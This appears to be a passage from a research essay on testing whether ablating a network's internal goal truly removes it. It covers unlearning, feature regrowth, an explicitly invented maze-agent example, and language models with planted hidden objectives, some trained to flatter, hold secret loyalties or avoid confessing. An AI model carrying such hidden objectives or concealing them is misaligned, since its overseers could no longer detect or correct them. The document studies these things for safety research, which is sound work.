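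Retraining also creates problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a new clue. If an attribution method picks out the pixels of a bird, the blank area is shaped like a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in the scores related to blurriness. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR measures a series of retrained models instead of the model being explained, so it reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about which features matter to that model.

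That last objection is serious for attribution, which is supposed to explain one network, but less serious here, because what a network would do if it had never had the goal is a question about a different network. But removing all the coins from the matched agent's training raises a problem similar to the one with missing pixels, because the coins' absence may change what the agent learns about mazes.

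### A perfect imitation that relearns quickly

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that imitates a matched model has really lost what the matched model lacks. They trained one language model on English and Korean text, and a matched model with the same architecture on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the matched model's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized network to do the same.

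Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The former bilingual model picked up Korean much faster than the matched model, while the new network learned it at about the same speed as the matched model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the missing ability was multiplication and division and the remaining one was addition and subtraction. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried.

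Because the new network had learned the same outputs as the former bilingual model, general skill in English or arithmetic can't explain the difference. Some of the old ability must have remained in the weights even though it no longer affected the outputs. Ablation doesn't change the weights, so an ablated model probably retains at least as much. However, these experiments removed abilities rather than goals, and the parts of a network that make it pursue a goal might be simpler and leave less behind.

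In small artificial networks, a suppressed ability partly returned without retraining. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes networks that compress 16 numbers into four and then reconstruct them. Further training suppressed the reconstruction of one feature but left the compression stage unchanged. The study scored how well the output still revealed the feature, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 networks, the average score fell from 0.795 to 0.540. Resetting one added constant to its old value raised it to 0.658, and resetting the related weights instead raised it to 0.705. Results varied a lot between networks, but resetting both always restored the original function exactly.

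Lee and colleagues use their finding to make unlearning harder to reverse. They first suppress the ability, then damage the weights by shrinking them and mixing in noise, and finally train the damaged network to imitate the suppressed one:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computation to produce.

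A researcher could also use imitation to examine a goal ablation, by training a randomly initialised network to copy the ablated agent. The copy would inherit none of the original's weights, so if it still pursued coins to some extent, or learned to pursue them faster than matched agents did, the ablated agent's behaviour must have contained a trace of the goal.

### Features that grow back

If training continues after an ablation, the network can rebuild what the ablation removed. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analyse how this happens. Their simplest network has two linear layers and predicts a label from several wanted features and one unwanted feature. They apply directional ablation to the unwanted feature on every run and keep training the network on the same task.

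The old encoding then stays as it is, because nothing along the removed direction affects the output and training therefore doesn't change it. But the network's errors are now correlated with the missing feature. Each training step reduces those errors by writing a little of the feature along a direction that the last layer already reads for the wanted features. With squared error, and an unwanted feature that is independent of the others, the first step restores

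η‖Pw‖²β

of the network's reliance on it. In this formula, η is the step size, β is the reliance before the ablation, and ‖Pw‖ is the length of the last layer's weight vector without its part along the removed direction. If β is 2, ‖Pw‖² is 1 and η is 0.1, the first step restores 0.2, or a tenth of the original reliance.

The formula does not depend on how the network encoded the feature before. A linear network that had never used the feature would therefore begin to learn it equally fast, provided its last layer read the wanted features in the same way. So a feature growing back is not in itself evidence that something survived the ablation, because any network trained on a task that rewards the feature will tend to acquire it. Lee and colleagues' evidence was that one model relearned faster than the matched model.

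Removing a feature each time it reappears can damage other features. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small network with ReLU layers, where the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. When they updated the removed direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, the feature had time to grow back in a form that a linear classifier could read. Removing it again lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the 65.2% possible without the feature, because its new encoding shared a direction with the wanted features. Ablating a regrown goal a second time might similarly damage other skills and so corrupt the agent.

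When they updated the direction every 10 steps or fewer, a linear classifier could hardly detect the feature, but a nonlinear one could read it almost perfectly, and accuracy stayed at 80% after another removal. The network had learned to encode the feature by combining it with the wanted features, and its later layers had learned to decode it. These figures come from one run of a toy network, but a large image classifier behaved similarly. After Fel and colleagues repeatedly applied LEACE to a middle layer during training, linear classifiers could barely tell from that layer whether the background was land or water, but they could tell again from the layer two layers later.

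An ordinary ablation experiment keeps the weights fixed, so this rebuilding doesn't happen. Rebuilding matters when someone wants to remove a goal and then keep training the agent.

### Six tests on an invented agent

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent sees a whole maze at once and walks to an exit. In training, it received a reward for each of the first three coins it collected in a game, but not for later ones. The colour of a coin also shows which of two doors is open. Five matched agents trained in the same mazes without any reward for coins, but they learned to use the colours because they needed to get through the doors.

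A researcher has found a component that seems to make the agent pursue coins, and tries four replacements for its activation:

- zero;
- its mean over ordinary mazes;
- its value in the same maze with the coin removed ("no coin");
- its value in the same maze with the coin present, but after the agent has already collected three ("quota full").

| Invented results | Intact | Five matched agents | Zero | Mean | No coin | Quota full |
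|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the route with a coin, out of two equal routes | 94% | 46–54% | 50% | 72% | 51% | 52% |
| Reaches the exit when there are no coins | 98% | 96–99% | 61% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Chooses the door that the coin's colour indicates | 96% | 93–97% | 50% | 51% | 50% | 95% |
| Walks into an empty dead end | 1% | 0–2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Distance from natural states with the quota full (1 = typical) | – | – | 6.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
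| Training updates needed to learn coin collecting | – | 8,000–11,000 | 2,900 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

One test is whether the agent behaves like one without the goal in situations where the goal would affect its choice. With two equally long routes to the exit, an agent that doesn't care about coins should take the route with the coin about half the time. The agent passes this test under three of the replacements, but under mean ablation it still prefers the coin. The mazes must offer a route without the coin, because otherwise every agent would collect it on the way to the exit. Passing doesn't show why the preference has gone. With the component set to zero, the agent may be choosing at random because it is confused.

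**Do other skills survive?** Zero ablation makes the agent much worse at reaching the exit, even in mazes without coins. The "no coin" replacement stops the agent from pursuing coins, but it also removes information about the coin's colour, which the agent needs for the door test. Only the "quota full" replacement leaves the agent able to use the colour. The intact agent also does well on these tests, so good results are not evidence that the goal has gone.

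One way to tell is to check whether the agent has a new or reversed target. An agent that avoided coins would take the coin's route much less than half the time, and none of these agents does. The walks into dead ends under zero and mean ablation could mean that the agent is pursuing something that isn't there, or that it is lost. Recording where it goes would help distinguish the two. If it always went to the square where coins had been in other mazes, as the maze agent did with borrowed cheese signals, that would point to a false target. However, researchers can only check for targets that someone has thought of.

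**Are the internal states natural?** Zero ablation puts the agent far from the states in which the goal is naturally inactive, which fits with its poor navigation. The "no coin" replacement is fairly close to those states and still fails the door test. A small distance therefore makes a side effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Replacing the component's value with zero, the "no coin" value or the "quota full" value removes the preference for coins, even though the three values are very different. This supports the claim that the preference depends on the component, although the three resulting agents still differ on doors and exits. Mean ablation gives a different result, but this doesn't refute the claim, since coins are common in ordinary mazes and the mean may keep the goal partly active. The most useful repetition would use a second way of making coins worthless, such as ending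 the game before the agent can spend them.

**Does the agent relearn the goal quickly?** The researcher now trains all the agents with coins rewarded again, keeping each replacement in place because the original goal would return at once without it. Most of the ablated agents learn to collect coins in 600 updates, while the matched agents need at least 8,000, so the ablated agents' weights still contain much of what coin collecting requires. The agent with the component set to zero learns more slowly, but probably because it rarely reaches a coin and so gets few rewards. Slow relearning can therefore be a sign of damage.

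The length of the relearning run also matters. Fel and colleagues show that if the other features partly predict the missing one, their linear network first compensates by using those features, and restores only about half of its earlier reliance on the missing one. Restoring the rest can take much longer, so a short run may understate how far the goal can return.

With its replacement in place and its weights fixed, the "quota full" agent behaves like an agent without the coin goal on every measure in the table. The relearning test shows that it would learn differently from such an agent if trained further. This difference hardly matters for explaining what the component does in the trained agent, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who plans to train the agent further and wants the goal to remain absent.

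### Language models with planted objectives

Researchers can plant an objective or habit in a language model by fine-tuning it, which should make these comparisons possible. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that ablated a planted objective and compared the resulting model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the objective.

The closest case is a study of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that language models can acquire from fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) computed the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned answers in Qwen2.5 models, then ablated that direction. This reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10% in a model fine-tuned on openly harmful data.

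They also had the data to train matched models. One of their harmful datasets contains bad medical advice and has a counterpart of the same size with good advice. A dataset of insecure code also has a counterpart with secure code. In one test, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2.1% of the time, and the one trained on secure code almost never did. If a model trained on good medical advice also almost never gives misaligned answers, the remaining 10% suggests that the ablation was incomplete. Comparing the content of the answers would be more informative than comparing the rates, because an ablated model might also give bad answers of a new kind. A tendency to give misaligned answers, like the habit of answering in German, is not necessarily a goal.

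Trying to prevent misalignment during training made it worse. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Pushing it away from random directions did not raise the rate. They suggest that the direction was only one part of a solution spread across the network. The rebuilding that Fel and colleagues describe could explain why misaligned answers persisted, but it doesn't obviously explain why their rate roughly doubled.

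Larger collections of suitable models now exist. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and tested how well an automated investigator could identify the behaviour. They compared these models with the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. That is not a matched control, because the trained models had also learned to play a fictitious assistant and to avoid confessing. A better control would be a model given the same fine-tuning, but with the hidden behaviour removed from the examples.

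In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) come closer to supplying such a control. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. To make some of these models, they repeated a stage of the original training of OLMo2-1B, a language model with public training data, and altered only part of the data to fit the quirk. Repeating that stage with the unaltered data would give a nearly ideal matched model.

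Their results also show why one planted objective would not be enough. They adjusted seven training methods so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, but the methods for reading the quirk from activations worked much better on some models than on others. Similarly, an ablation might remove a preference for Italian food from a model that learned it in a separate round of fine-tuning, but fail on a model that learned it during its main training.
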